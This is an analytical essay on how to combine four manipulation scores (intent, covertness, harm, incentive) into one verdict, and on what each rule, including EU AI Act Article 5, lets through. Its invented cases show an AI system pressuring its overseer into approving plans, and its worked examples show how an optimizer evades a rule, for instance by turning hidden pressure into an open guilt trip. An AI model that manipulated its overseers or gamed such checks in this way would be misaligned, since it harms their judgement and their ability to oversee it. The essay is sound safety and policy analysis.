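# Combining Intent, Covertness, Harm and Incentive Scores into One Verdict on Manipulation

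## What are the four scores, and why combine them?

Manipulation is a way of influencing people that falls somewhere between honest persuasion, which offers reasons, and coercion, which takes away the acceptable alternatives. Philosophers disagree about what exactly it is. This has become a practical problem for artificial intelligence, because anyone who wants to forbid an AI system to manipulate people needs a test for when it has done so. One common approach is to score the system's conduct on four features: whether the system intended the influence, hid it, did harm by it and had an incentive for it. Someone must then choose a rule for combining the four scores into a yes or a no, and different rules give different answers about the same conduct.

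Philosophers were debating how to combine the features of manipulation before the question arose for AI. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised March 2026) sorts most accounts into three families, which define manipulation as bypassing the target's reason, as tricking the target into a faulty belief or emotion, or as applying pressure too weak to count as coercion. Every family has trouble with ordinary examples. The idea that manipulation is hidden influence fits misdirection well, but people who are being nagged or guilt-tripped usually know what is happening. Trickery doesn't cover nagging either. Some philosophers therefore count either trickery or pressure as manipulation, at least one treats manipulation as a blend of the two, and others deny that any list of necessary and sufficient conditions will work.

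### The four axes

The four features come from *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023), which calls them axes and draws them from earlier definitions of manipulation by humans and algorithms. The paper focuses mainly on manipulation that designers did not intend, which a system might learn by imitating human text or by being rewarded for manipulating people.

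**Intent.** A system has intent to perform a behaviour if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. This definition is meant to separate systematic patterns from accidents, and Carroll and colleagues add that it implies nothing about whether the system has a mind or moral status. One definition they review, by Ashton, requires that the system had alternatives, could observe the result, foresaw that its action would cause the result, and benefited from it. Another approach is to change the circumstances and see whether the system keeps adjusting its conduct to preserve its influence over a person. A system that does so looks like a planner, unlike one that stumbles on the same conduct once while trying out random actions in training.

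**Covertness** is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change their behaviour, beliefs or preferences. Someone scrolling through a feed may not realise that software chose the order, or may know that but not know what its makers trained it to maximize. The first is a stronger form of unawareness, and it isn't obvious which form should count.

**Harm.** The harm axis measures how much the system's behaviour negatively affects the people it influences. Under the counterfactual definition, the most precise one that Carroll and colleagues discuss, an action harms a person if she would have been better off, on balance, without it. Their example of influence that might score low is changing the default on an organ donor form, which raises registrations by relying on inertia. They note that one could still call the loss of deliberation a harm in itself.

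**Incentive.** A system has an incentive for a behaviour if the behaviour increases its reward, or decreases its loss, during training. A recommender system trained on engagement has an incentive to make its users more predictable, since predictable users are easier to keep engaged. A causal influence diagram makes this precise with a graph whose nodes represent the system's decisions, the relevant variables in its environment and the utility that training optimizes. The system has an incentive to control a variable X, such as a user's preferences, when a path runs from its decisions to its utility through X. The system may never follow that path, so intent is scored separately.

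The four scores cover different kinds of fact. Incentive is about how developers trained the system, intent is about how the system arrives at its behaviour, covertness is about what another person knows, and harm is about the outcome. All four are hard to measure, and it is debatable whether their scores should be added together.

Carroll and colleagues don't say how to combine them. The published version of their paper maps a space of possible definitions and leaves the choice open. For each axis it gives reasons against relying on it:

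- Incentive is neither necessary nor sufficient, since a randomly initialized system could, with tiny probability, behave as manipulatively as one likes.
- Intent has no agreed measure and no agreed threshold, yet a definition without it would catch the accidental behaviour of a system that was only exploring.
- Harm requires a contested judgement about which changes in a person are bad. A definition that ignores harm and counts all intentional influence, however, would condemn software that orders maths exercises so that students learn more.

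They come closest to a commitment on covertness, which they say "seems likely to be a prerequisite" for manipulation. They reason that a person who knows about the influence and assents to it has been persuaded, while a person who knows and doesn't assent has been coerced. But requiring covertness would rule out the open guilt trip, a familiar counterexample that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists among things people commonly call manipulation.

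### Why one verdict

Perhaps nobody should combine the scores. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Anne Barnhill argues that for many purposes in applied ethics, defining manipulation matters less than finding the specific feature that provoked the complaint and asking whether influence of that sort is a problem. This seems right for an auditor writing up a system's behaviour, because readers learn more from four scores with a paragraph on each than from a one-word verdict.

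A prohibition requires yes-or-no decisions, such as whether a developer releases a system or whether a regulator acts, but manipulation itself may well be a matter of degree, as the philosopher Shlomo Cohen argues. Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar who proposes a right against manipulation, accepts that the everyday concept may be hard to define precisely. He thinks an approximate definition is enough if it picks out the forms that governments should regulate.

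The need to combine the scores is even more direct in training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way to train language models, developers first fit a reward model to approximate human preferences. They then train the system to raise the reward model's output, which is a single number. If a developer subtracts a separate penalty for each of the four axes from that number, the penalties add up to a weighted score, even if the developer meant to avoid choosing a rule for combining them.

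Imposing a single fixed penalty on manipulation also requires choosing a rule for combining the four scores. In a thought experiment from *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, programmers impose a penalty of 100 units on any event "categorized as" the AI giving people heroin. The size of such a penalty is easy to set, but the penalty can't apply until events have been sorted into the category. For manipulation, the rule for combining the scores does that sorting.

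### Notation

The vector *s(x)* = (*i*, *c*, *h*, *n*) gives the scores of a piece of conduct *x* for intent, covertness, harm and incentive. Each score runs from 0 (the feature is absent) to 1 (fully present). Measurements on other scales need converting first. One conversion in the OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), a guide to combining unlike quantities into an index, subtracts the lowest observed value and divides by the range.

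Each axis has a cut-off, and a score at or above it meets the axis. An aggregation rule *f* takes the four scores and returns one of two verdicts, flagged or permitted. The decision boundary is the set of score combinations that separates flagged conduct from permitted conduct. The main candidates for *f* are:

- A **conjunctive rule** flags conduct only if every axis meets its cut-off.
- A **disjunctive rule** flags conduct if at least one axis does.
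- A **counting rule** flags conduct if at least *k* axes do. Setting *k* = 4 gives the conjunctive rule and *k* = 1 the disjunctive one.
- A **weighted score** multiplies each score by a weight, adds the results and flags conduct if the total reaches a single cut-off *T*: *w*₁*i* + *w*₂*c* + *w*₃*h* + *w*₄*n* ≥ *T*.
- A **veto** is one test whose failure blocks permission or reward, whatever the other scores are.

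The main difference among these rules is whether scores can make up for one another. Under a compensatory rule, a low score on one axis can offset a high score on another. The weighted score is the standard example. With equal weights, conduct that becomes 0.2 less covert can become 0.2 more harmful and keep the same total. The OECD handbook warns that people tend to read weights as measures of importance, when in a weighted sum they are rates of exchange. If some goals can't be traded off, so that no gain in economic performance could excuse a loss in social cohesion, the handbook advises using a non-compensatory method instead of a sum.

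Under a non-compensatory rule, some scores cannot be offset by others, however large those others are. The term comes partly from research on how people shop. According to *Compensatory versus noncompensatory models for predicting consumer preferences* (Dieckmann, Dippold and Dietrich, 2009), the standard models in that field assumed that shoppers weigh and add up every attribute of a product, while evidence grew that people use simpler shortcuts. The Marketing Dictionary's entry on *choice criteria* lists both the conjunctive and disjunctive rules as non-compensatory.

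A conjunctive rule is strict for a shopper, who accepts a product only if it passes every criterion. The same rule is lenient when used to flag manipulation, because conduct goes unflagged if it falls short on any one axis. A reviewer as strict as the shopper would permit conduct only when all four scores stay below their cut-offs, which is a disjunctive rule for flags. "Non-compensatory" therefore means only that a score on one axis can't offset a score on another, not that the rule is strict. For example, if a rule requires all four axes and covertness is 0.2, below its cut-off, raising harm from 0.6 to 1.0 cannot produce a flag.

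Counting rules don't fit neatly into this scheme. A very high score on one axis can't make up for a score that just misses the cut-off on another, but meeting the cut-off on one axis can substitute for meeting it on another.

### What an optimizer does to a rule

If the choice of rule did not affect conduct, one could compare rules by counting their mistakes on past cases. A capable AI system makes this much harder, because training, or the system's own planning, may search for whatever conduct earns the most reward under the rule in force. Call any such system or process an optimizer. Its problem is to maximize the reward *R(x)* over all available conduct *x* for which *f(s(x))* = permitted.

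If the most rewarding conduct is already permitted, the rule changes nothing. Otherwise the optimizer takes the best of what remains, and there is a simple reason to expect that to lie right next to the boundary. Suppose reward rises steadily with the harm score, and suppose the best permitted conduct scores 0.3 on harm where the rule would tolerate anything under 0.5. Then slightly more harmful conduct would still be permitted and would pay better, so the conduct at 0.3 was not the best after all. The search settles only when the score is just under 0.5. (This assumes that the system can adjust its conduct in small steps and that reward keeps rising. If reward peaks at 0.3, the optimizer stays there.)

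Arbital's *Edge instantiation* proposes more generally that, for most goals people might try to write down or teach, the highest-scoring solution lies at an extreme edge of the solution space and looks bizarre to the people who set the goal. Its first example is an AI trained to make humans smile. The number of smiling faces is largest when the faces are as small as possible, so the optimum is a universe full of microscopic ones. The article credits the computer scientist Stuart Russell with the underlying observation that maximizing some aspects of a solution tends to push unconstrained aspects to extreme values. Under a rule over four axes, a score should therefore end up just beneath any cut-off that binds, and should go as high as it can on any axis that the rule leaves free and along which reward rises.

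A yes-or-no verdict does not remove this pressure, even though a system gains nothing by doing better than "permitted". In Arbital's example, an agent that gets 1 if a cauldron holds at least four buckets of water and 0 otherwise can still raise its chance of success from 99.9% to 99.99% by refilling the cauldron repeatedly. Similarly, a system that faces an uncertain reviewer has a reason to raise the probability of a "permitted" verdict, in addition to any reason it has to behave well.

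A second idea, the nearest unblocked strategy, describes what an optimizer may do after a ban. If a system's best option is X and its designers add a penalty meant to exclude X, then according to Arbital the next-best option may be the one most similar to X that doesn't trigger the penalty. In the heroin thought experiment, the AI has the goal of producing human happiness. After the first penalty it turns to cocaine, then to an unlisted drug, then to paying humans to administer the drugs. Each patch appears to work until the system becomes capable enough to find the next option.

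*nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains why the substitutes are so similar to the original behaviour. The system attempted the banned behaviour because it was worth a lot by the system's own measure, so very similar behaviour is probably worth a lot too. For example, a cleaning robot forbidden to break white vases breaks a blue one instead.

Neither article reports an experiment, and Arbital calls edge instantiation a hypothesized problem. There is at least one historical case, from a commenter on the LessWrong post, that follows the predicted sequence, though it is a single anecdote from a game. Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat, designed fleets for a naval wargame tournament and found that it could use warships as fuel tenders, swapping them with damaged ships at the front. The rules explicitly allowed this,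 but players had hardly ever tried it. The tournament directors changed the rules for 1982. According to Lenat, the changes opened more loopholes than they closed, including one that made it worthwhile to sink one's own damaged ships so they wouldn't slow the fleet.

Arbital also gives three conditions under which to expect the problem: the system is searching for ways to reach a goal, the domain is too rich for anyone to list every option similar to the banned one, and the designers lack an exact specification of what they value. Influence over a person plainly meets the second condition, unlike noughts and crosses, where one can ban the centre square and check that no other square does the same job.

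Commenters have raised two serious objections. One, under the Arbital article, doubted that anyone would build a powerful system to maximize something minus ad hoc penalties, since that plan "looks totally doomed". Another, under the vase post, said that a child told off for breaking a white vase doesn't conclude that breaking blue ones is allowed, and asked why a capable AI would read a correction so narrowly. The post itself similarly proposes that the system should learn from a handful of patches what they are collectively meant to prevent.

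Scoring conduct on four general features is already a step in that direction. It replaces a list of forbidden tactics with a description of what they have in common, roughly as "don't break vases" replaces a list of the colours of vase not to break. That should make the nearest substitute for a forbidden tactic harder to find, but there is still a boundary between flagged and permitted conduct. If the conduct an optimizer would otherwise choose is flagged, it will look for the easiest change in scores that gets a permit, and the rule determines which changes are enough. Whether the result is any better for the person affected depends on which score changed, and on whether the conduct itself changed too.

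### Six cases

Six invented cases make the rules easier to compare. In each, an AI system influences the person who oversees its work and can approve or refuse its plans. The scores are illustrative, not measured. The cut-off is 0.5 on every axis.

| Case | Conduct | Intent | Covertness | Harm | Incentive | Axes met |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Open argument for a plan that serves the system | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | Intent, incentive |
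| B | Hidden pressure towards a harmful approval | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 | All four |
| C | Open guilt trip | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.8 | Intent, harm, incentive |
| D | Misleading framing copied from training data, without planning | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.3 | Covertness, harm |
| E | Hidden nudge that benefits the person | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.3 | Intent, covertness |
| F | Middling conduct on every axis | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | None |

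Cases A and B are easy to judge. In A, the system has a goal and argues for it openly. This is persuasion on almost any account, and a rule that flags it would forbid the system from arguing for its goal. B has all four features, so a rule that permits it is useless.

Thoughtful people disagree about the next three cases. Calling C manipulation fits ordinary usage but conflicts with the view of Carroll and colleagues that manipulation must be covert. D is the imitation problem, in which a language model misleads the overseer by reproducing a misleading pattern from its training text, with no plan behind it. Its incentive score is 0.3 rather than zero because imitating that text lowered the model's loss in training, even though misleading this particular overseer gains it nothing. E resembles a paternalistic nudge, such as a form with a helpful default. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy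 notes that showing a nudge to be good for its target doesn't settle whether it is wrongfully manipulative.

F is ambiguous in another way. Four scores of 0.45 could come from a clumsy, mildly self-serving message that no sensible reviewer would bother with, or from an optimizer that learned where the cut-offs are and stayed just below each one.

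## What gets through if all four features are required?

With all the cut-offs at 0.5, the conjunctive rule amounts to checking the lowest of the four scores:

flag *x* if min(*i*, *c*, *h*, *n*) ≥ 0.5

Of the six cases, the rule flags only B, the hidden pressure towards a harmful approval, whose lowest score is 0.8. It correctly leaves A, the open argument, unflagged. The open guilt trip in C is not flagged because its covertness score is only 0.2. The copied misleading framing in D scores too low on intent and incentive, and the beneficial nudge in E scores too low on harm and incentive. F misses all four thresholds by 0.05 each.

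The rule classifies both easy cases correctly and resolves the disputed ones in the system's favor, which is reasonable for a prohibition with heavy penalties. But the six cases are fixed, so they don't show how well the rule would work against an optimizer that adapts to it.

The possible score combinations form a four-dimensional cube, and the rule flags only the corner where all four scores are at least 0.5, which is 0.5⁴, or one sixteenth, of the volume. This fraction gives an idea of how much the rule permits, but it doesn't estimate how often the rule would flag real conduct, which isn't spread evenly over the cube. A system can avoid being flagged by lowering any one of the four scores below 0.5.

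### The cheapest way out

To get the lowest score under 0.5, an optimizer has to bring down only one of the four. It can solve four separate problems, each time keeping a different score under the cut-off and maximizing reward with the other three left free, and then pick the result with the highest reward. The rule therefore lowers the optimizer's reward only by as much as the least restrictive of the four constraints does.

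Take B, which scores 0.9 on intent, 0.9 on covertness, 0.8 on harm and 0.8 on incentive. Suppose it earns 10 units of reward, and suppose that lowering each score has the following invented price:

| Axis | Score in B | Drop to get under 0.5 | Reward lost per 0.1 | Total lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | 0.9 | just over 0.4 | 2 | about 8 |
| Covertness | 0.9 | just over 0.4 | 0.5 | about 2 |
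| Harm | 0.8 | just over 0.3 | 1 | about 3 |
| Incentive | 0.8 | just over 0.3 | 3 | about 9 |

Lowering the covertness score loses the least reward, so the optimizer settles at (0.9, 0.49, 0.8, 0.8), where it gets a permit and keeps about 8 of its 10 units of reward. The new conduct is close to the guilt trip in C. With covertness below the threshold, nothing limits the other three scores. If the more open version works less well, and a higher harm score would recover some of the lost reward, harm can rise to 1.0 without producing a flag.

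If different axes were hard to lower, the optimizer might choose a different one, but it would still choose the easiest. Making three axes very hard to lower is wasted effort if the fourth stays easy. Adding a fifth required feature can never make the rule harder to evade, because the optimizer can still lower whichever of the original four is easiest. This is a bit counterintuitive, since a definition with more conditions looks more careful.

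Incentive depends on training, so a deployed system can't lower its incentive score by behaving differently. A developer who wants a permit can lower that score by changing what training rewards. In practice, the system itself can avoid a verdict of manipulation only by lowering its score for intent, covertness or harm.

### Lowering a feature and lowering its score

So far, a lower score has meant different conduct. But a reviewer has only measurements, and a measured score can fall even when the feature it measures hasn't changed.

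Even a real reduction in one feature doesn't always benefit the person being influenced. If harm falls, she is better off by definition. If covertness falls, she knows more about what the system is doing to her and may be able to refuse. If only intent falls, she faces the same hidden and harmful influence, though she benefits a little because a system without a plan won't adapt when she resists. A drop in incentive may prevent later manipulation, and Carroll and colleagues expect training incentives to produce a significant portion of the manipulative behaviour that systems learn, but it doesn't change the conduct she has already experienced. Under the conjunctive rule, all four improvements count as equally good reasons for a permit.

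The measured scores are shaky on every axis. Carroll and colleagues describe the weaknesses as ordinary research problems, with no adversary in mind:

- For covertness, one could ask people whether they noticed the system changing their behaviour, but the question itself may predispose them to say yes. The survey would then overstate their awareness and make the covertness score too low.
- For intent, a system may represent the world with concepts unlike human ones. Its planning might not look like planning to influence anybody's mental state, even if that is the result.
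- For harm, the score depends on what one assumes would have happened otherwise. A recommender system looks less harmful next to a competitor's bad recommender than next to no platform at all.
- For incentive, it is often ambiguous which variables and arrows belong in the causal diagram. An analyst who leaves out a path leaves out the incentive that runs along it.

A system can benefit from these errors without trying to deceive anyone. If training rewards a "permitted" verdict, it will favour any conduct that scores low, whatever the reason. When the rule requires all four features, one such error is enough for the conduct to be permitted. Suppose each of the four measurements has an independent 10% chance of missing a feature that is present. The chance of detecting all four is 0.9⁴, about 66%, so the rule would miss about a third of the conduct that has all four features, even before any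 optimization.

Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, argues that a chatbot can harm users who know they are talking to an AI, and points to growing evidence that labels disclosing that a chatbot is an AI deepen users' trust in it. If that evidence holds up, a label could lower a chatbot's covertness score while strengthening its influence.

### Definitions of this form

Definitions of manipulation that require several conditions at once usually have fewer than four. In their 2019 work on online manipulation, Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as "intentionally and covertly influencing" someone's decisions by "targeting and exploiting their decision-making vulnerabilities", as quoted by Carroll and colleagues. This definition requires intent, covertness and the exploitation of a weakness, but not harm or a benefit to the manipulator. The hidden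 nudge in case E therefore counts as manipulation if it works through a weakness such as inertia, even though it does the person good.

Dropping the harm requirement means a system can no longer avoid a verdict of manipulation by being less harmful. But it can still avoid that verdict by being less covert, which was the easiest way in the worked example.

An early version of Carroll and colleagues' paper included a conjunctive definition in its abstract, but the final version leaves it out. Franklin, Moreira Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, quote it: a system is manipulative if it "acts as if it were pursuing an incentive to change a human", or another agent, "intentionally and covertly". This definition requires three of the four axes, again without harm. The words "as if" loosen the incentive requirement somewhat, since a language model that has picked up a manipulative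 pattern from its training text might act as if it had something to gain from a particular person when it doesn't.

To give regulators something they could apply, Franklin and colleagues turned the three axes into a test. A case meets the test if the system receives a reward (or reduces its loss) when it aims for an outcome through a specific action, and that action is highly covert. They define "aims for" using Ashton's account of intent, which has four conditions, so the full test has six, all of which must be met. Ashton's condition that the system benefits from the outcome partly repeats the incentive requirement. An investigator must also establish his other three conditions, and the system is cleared if any one of them is not met.

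The same paper contains a better idea for such a test. In discussing subliminal techniques, Franklin and colleagues favour a broad definition from other researchers, which covers influence when the person is likely to be unaware of the attempt, of how it works, or of its effects on her judgement. Any one of these is enough, so a system falls outside the definition only if it leaves her aware of all three.

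This changes the calculation for B. Suppose the system loses 2 units if the person is aware of the attempt, another 3 if they are aware of how it works, and another 4 if they are aware of the effects. Avoiding the verdict by dropping covertness now loses the system 9 units instead of 2, so the feature it can drop with the smallest loss becomes harm, at 3. A conjunctive rule will always have a feature that is easiest to drop, but the rule's designers have some say over which one it is. They should probably want it to be harm, provided they can measure harm, because dropping it most reliably leaves the person better off.

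### Article 5 of the EU AI Act

The most consequential rule of this form is Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025. Breaking it can cost a company up to 35 million euros or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The website artificialintelligenceact.eu carries the text in the Official Journal version of June 2024. With ∧ for "and" and ∨ for "or", one can write the prohibition like this:

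```
  (placed on the market ∨ put into service ∨ used)
∧ (subliminal ∨ purposefully manipulative ∨ deceptive technique)
∧ (objective ∨ effect of materially distorting behaviour)
∧  appreciably impaired ability to make an informed decision
∧  a decision the person would not otherwise have taken
∧ (significant harm caused ∨ significant harm reasonably likely)
```

The last line has another "or" inside it, since the harm may fall on the person herself, on another person or on a group.

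Judging by the available summaries, this wording is still current. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, and Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026), a law firm's overview of the changes, lists two new prohibitions under Article 5 and no change to point (a). The new prohibitions concern intimate images made without consent and child sexual abuse material, and apply from 2 December 2026.

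*EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* groups the third, fourth and fifth lines into a single condition, making four in total. The Commission says all four must hold at once, with a plausible causal link from the technique through the distorted behaviour to the harm. It also wants the prohibitions read narrowly because they carry the Act's highest fines. Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, repeats the list of cumulative conditions in *Prohibited practices*. The guidelines are non-binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say, according to the Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025).

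Although its outer structure is conjunctive, Article 5(1)(a) is quite far from requiring all four axes. It never mentions incentive. It doesn't require anyone to intend the distortion either, because "objective" and "effect" are alternatives, and the European Commission calls intent sufficient but not necessary. The Commission reads the word "purposefully" as describing techniques that are designed, or objectively aim, to undermine a person's autonomy, and it says the clause covers systems that manipulate people without any human intending it. Its example is a system that learns manipulative techniques from its training data, citing the paper by Carroll and colleagues.

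Covertness is not strictly necessary either. Subliminal techniques are covert by nature, but the Commission reads the clause on manipulative techniques as covering people who know that someone is trying to influence them and still can't control or resist the effect.

The Act may therefore cover some of the cases that a strict four-axis rule lets through. It could cover the guilt trip in C if the person can't resist the pressure and the harm is significant. D is harder to place because the Commission would cover manipulation that a system learned from its data, but exempts "merely incidental" manipulative behaviour as long as the provider took appropriate precautions against likely significant harm. A single misleading answer copied from training text could plausibly be either covered or exempt.

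The clause that is easiest to fall outside is significant harm. The first line covers nearly every way of supplying or using a system, and the second and third offer alternatives that a system would have to avoid all together. The harm clause has alternatives as well, but they all depend on the adjective "significant", which the Act leaves undefined. The Commission says that manipulative systems which aren't reasonably likely to cause significant harm are in principle outside the prohibition. Some of its examples are striking:

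- A therapeutic chatbot uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking. The users' temporary discomfort doesn't count as significant harm, because the long-term benefit to their health outweighs it.
- A security course sends staff imitation phishing messages that exploit cognitive biases without their awareness. The distortion is temporary and serves their training.
- A companion app with a humanlike design makes its users more engaged, but does not otherwise manipulate them in a way likely to cause serious harm or unhealthy dependency.

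In the smoking example, a benefit offsets a harm within the harm clause. So even if a rule doesn't let one clause compensate for another, whether a single clause is met may still depend on weighing considerations against each other.

Changing the wording of one clause also affects the whole rule. The European Parliament's June 2023 version, which Franklin and colleagues reproduce, covered conduct that "is likely to cause" significant harm, while the final text says "reasonably likely". The Commission connects this phrase to whether the provider could have foreseen the harm and took measures to prevent it, so a developer can defend itself on grounds other than the outcome.

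If a system escapes the prohibition by becoming genuinely less harmful, the prohibition has achieved much of its purpose. The worry is harm that stays just below the threshold for each person or each conversation. The Commission's criteria for significance partly address this by including cumulative effects, the number of people affected, their vulnerability, and how long the harm lasts. Krook accepts that the Act covers harms that build up over time, but still thinks it unlikely to prevent the damage a chatbot can do over weeks or years of seemingly insignificant conversations. That concern seems fair, because an investigator would have to connect a deterioration in someone's mental health to many exchanges that each look minor.

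The requirement of a decision that the person would not otherwise have taken could also be the weakest clause, because nobody observes what she would have done without the system. But the Commission lowers the burden here by accepting effects that are likely even if they haven't fully materialized, and by letting authorities ask how an average member of the targeted group would respond. In the harm requirement, nothing softens the word "significant" itself.

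Conduct that falls outside Article 5(1)(a) may still be illegal. EU consumer law also prohibits misleading and aggressive commercial practices, and the Commission notes that this law has no threshold of significant harm, so a business may break it even while keeping its system's harm below the AI Act's threshold. But consumer law protects consumers in commercial dealings, and it wouldn't obviously help an overseer whose AI system is pressing her to approve its plan.

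### Manipulation in plain sight

The standard objection to requiring covertness is that open guilt trips would not count as manipulation. Cardiff University's *Unravelling the Complexity of Manipulation Theories* (2024), a post in a series on digital manipulation, calls covertness too strict a requirement, one that is often missing from clear cases. It cites a 2021 study of manipulative web design whose title quotes a user: "I am definitely manipulated, even when I am aware of it."

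Carroll and colleagues reply that open influence is persuasion if the person assents to it and coercion if she doesn't. But this doesn't fit well with the definition of coercion they cite elsewhere in the paper, on which a coercer leaves the target only one acceptable choice. A guilt trip doesn't do that, since the overseer in case C can still refuse the plan and will merely feel bad about it. She has not freely assented, but she still has acceptable options, so there seems to be a category between persuasion and coercion.

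One could instead say that the guilt trip is more covert than it looks. The overseer knows that the system is pressing her, but she may not know how the pressure works or how far it has shifted her judgement. On the broad definition, which includes three kinds of unawareness, C's covertness score might rise from 0.2 to above 0.5, and the conjunctive rule would then flag C. But people rarely know exactly how an honest argument changed their minds either. If that sort of partial unawareness is enough, the covertness axis no longer separates manipulation from persuasion, which is its purpose.

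Franklin and colleagues take a third position. They think more covertness means more manipulation on average and call it a good proxy, but they accept the guilt-trip example and warn that relying on covertness can backfire. This is sensible, but it fits poorly with their own test, which looks for highly covert actions. A rule shouldn't require covertness if covertness is only evidence of manipulation.

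A regulator could also accept that open pressure gets through. Such pressure may be unpleasant, but its target can recognize it, complain about it and resist it, so perhaps a prohibition with large fines should not cover it. For manipulation between people, I find no decisive objection to this argument in the definitions above, and a narrow rule is at least defensible.

The choice is much harder to defend for a rule that an optimizer will be working against. A definition that fits ordinary usage except for guilt trips might misclassify a small share of the conduct that people complain about. But a system that searches for the best permitted conduct will turn to guilt trips if acting openly is easier than the alternatives. In that case, the number of counterexamples in ordinary life is a poor guide to how often they will occur under the rule.

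### The case for requiring intent

The best argument for requiring all four features comes from Carroll and colleagues and concerns accidents. A system that is only trying out random actions in training might score 0.1 on intent and 0.8 on each of the other three features. Without the intent requirement, the rule would flag an action that the system took once and may never repeat.

Whether to exclude the accidental case depends on what the verdict is for. It matters that the conduct was an accident if a flag means a fine or a finding of fault. But if a flag only means that developers should correct the behaviour before it becomes a habit, they would want to know about the accident, because the system has just been rewarded for it.

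Requiring all four features also lets through cases in which nobody intended to manipulate. The Cardiff University post gives the example of automated A/B testing, in which software shows two versions of a web page to different users and adopts the one that performs better. A designer who only wanted a good page may end up with one that exploits its visitors, and many people would call that page manipulative.

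This example counts strongly against definitions that require a guilty human mind, but less against the behavioural definition of Carroll and colleagues, which requires only that the system behave like a planner. Software that measures each page's effect on sales and keeps the one that sells most might meet that definition. The case is borderline because the software compares results afterwards rather than foreseeing them, and Ashton's account would require foresight.

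Laws differ on whether manipulation must be intentional. Carroll and colleagues report that the United States requires intent for market manipulation, while the United Kingdom does not. Most American law on deceptive trade practices doesn't require intent, but courts treat proof of it as key evidence. That compromise is attractive for AI systems too, although it makes intent one consideration among several rather than a requirement.

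### Four probable elements

So far the four scores have measured how much of each feature is present. A reviewer may also be unsure whether a feature meets its cut-off, and a rule that requires all four features handles that doubt badly. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen made this problem well known in *The Probable and the Provable* (1977), a book about proof in court. In a civil case, the claimant usually has to show that the claim is more likely than not to be true. Most claims have several elements, and each element can meet that standard even when the claim as a whole doesn't.

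Suppose that the evidence makes it 80% probable that a system's conduct meets the cut-off for intent, 80% probable for covertness, and the same for harm and incentive. (These are probabilities, and a harm score of 0.8 is something else.) If the four are independent, the probability that all of them are present is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.4096, or about 41%.

Two reviewers can both require all four features, look at the same evidence, and still disagree. One checks each feature separately, finds each more likely than not, and flags the conduct, while the other asks whether all four are present together and finds that they probably aren't.

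Without assuming independence, the probability that all four features are present could be anywhere from 20% to 80%. It can't exceed 80% because each feature has only an 80% chance of being present. The lower limit comes from the 20% chance that each feature is absent. If no two are ever absent together, those chances add up to an 80% chance that one is missing, which leaves a 20% chance that all four are present.

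The chance that all four features are present is probably above 41%, because some of them tend to occur together. A system that had an incentive to influence people is more likely to have learned to plan how to do so. If an incentive raises the probability of intent to 95%, both are present with probability 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76. If covertness and harm remain independent, the probability of all four is 0.76 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 49%, which is still just under half despite the strong link between intent and incentive.

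Requiring proof that all the elements are present together makes the rule more lenient still. With four independent elements, each must be about 84% probable before the combination passes 50%. For the six conditions in the test by Franklin and colleagues, the figure is about 89% if they are treated as independent. An optimizer can also avoid the verdict by slightly increasing doubt about each element, without bringing any single axis below its cut-off. If every element goes from 90% to 83% probable, the combination falls from about 66% to about 47%.

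Checking the elements one by one closes that loophole but creates the opposite mistake, which is finding manipulation when an element is missing. Four independent elements that are each 51% probable all pass, even though the chance that all four are present is under 7%. A regulator who fined companies on that basis would usually be wrong about at least one required element.

Cohen concluded that proof in court doesn't follow the ordinary mathematics of probability. He proposed grading the support for each element by how many relevant tests it has survived, and giving a conjunction the grade of its weakest element. This gets rid of the shrinking product. It also has the same form as the conjunctive rule, except that it takes the minimum of the strengths of evidence instead of the scores. A system that could keep the evidence weak on one element would again not need to do anything about the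 other three.

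## What goes wrong if any one feature, or any three, is enough?

If the trouble with requiring all four features is that a single low score clears the conduct, the obvious repair is to let a single high score condemn it. The disjunctive rule checks the highest of the four scores instead of the lowest:

flag *x* if max(*i*, *c*, *h*, *n*) ≥ 0.5

This rule flags A to E and misses only F, which scores 0.45 on all four features. It flags the open guilt trip, the copied misleading framing and the hidden nudge, all of which the conjunctive rule permits. It also flags A, where the system openly argued for its plan, because A scores 0.9 on intent and 0.8 on incentive.

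The two rules are mirror images. With cut-offs of 0.5, the conjunctive rule flags one sixteenth of the possible score combinations, while the disjunctive rule permits one sixteenth. Both are non-compensatory, but in opposite directions: under the conjunctive rule one low score always acquits, and under the disjunctive rule no low score can. A veto on permission belongs with the disjunctive rule, since a reviewer who refuses every plan that fails a harm test will refuse it however openly the system argued for it. (The full disjunctive rule amounts to four such vetoes, one per axis.)

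The disjunctive rule looks much better than the conjunctive one against an optimizer. In the worked example for B, getting one score below its cut-off reduced the reward by between 2 and 9 units. Under the disjunctive rule, the optimizer has to get all four below their cut-offs. If the losses are additive, it gives up about 22 units, more than twice the 10 that B earns, so it would do better to abandon the hidden pressure. The worst conduct that would still avoid a verdict of manipulation is like F, with every score just under 0.5.

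But the same strictness can make the rule useless as a guide to behaviour. Suppose developers rewarded a system in training whenever its overseer approved a plan. Every way of winning approval, including a good argument, would meet the incentive cut-off. Carroll and colleagues suggest that this situation is common, because language models trained on human feedback likely have an incentive to get approval by any means possible unless something constrains them. If a flag carries a fixed penalty, such a system receives the same penalty for honest persuasion as for hidden pressure, so the penalty gives it no reason to avoid hidden pressure when that works better.

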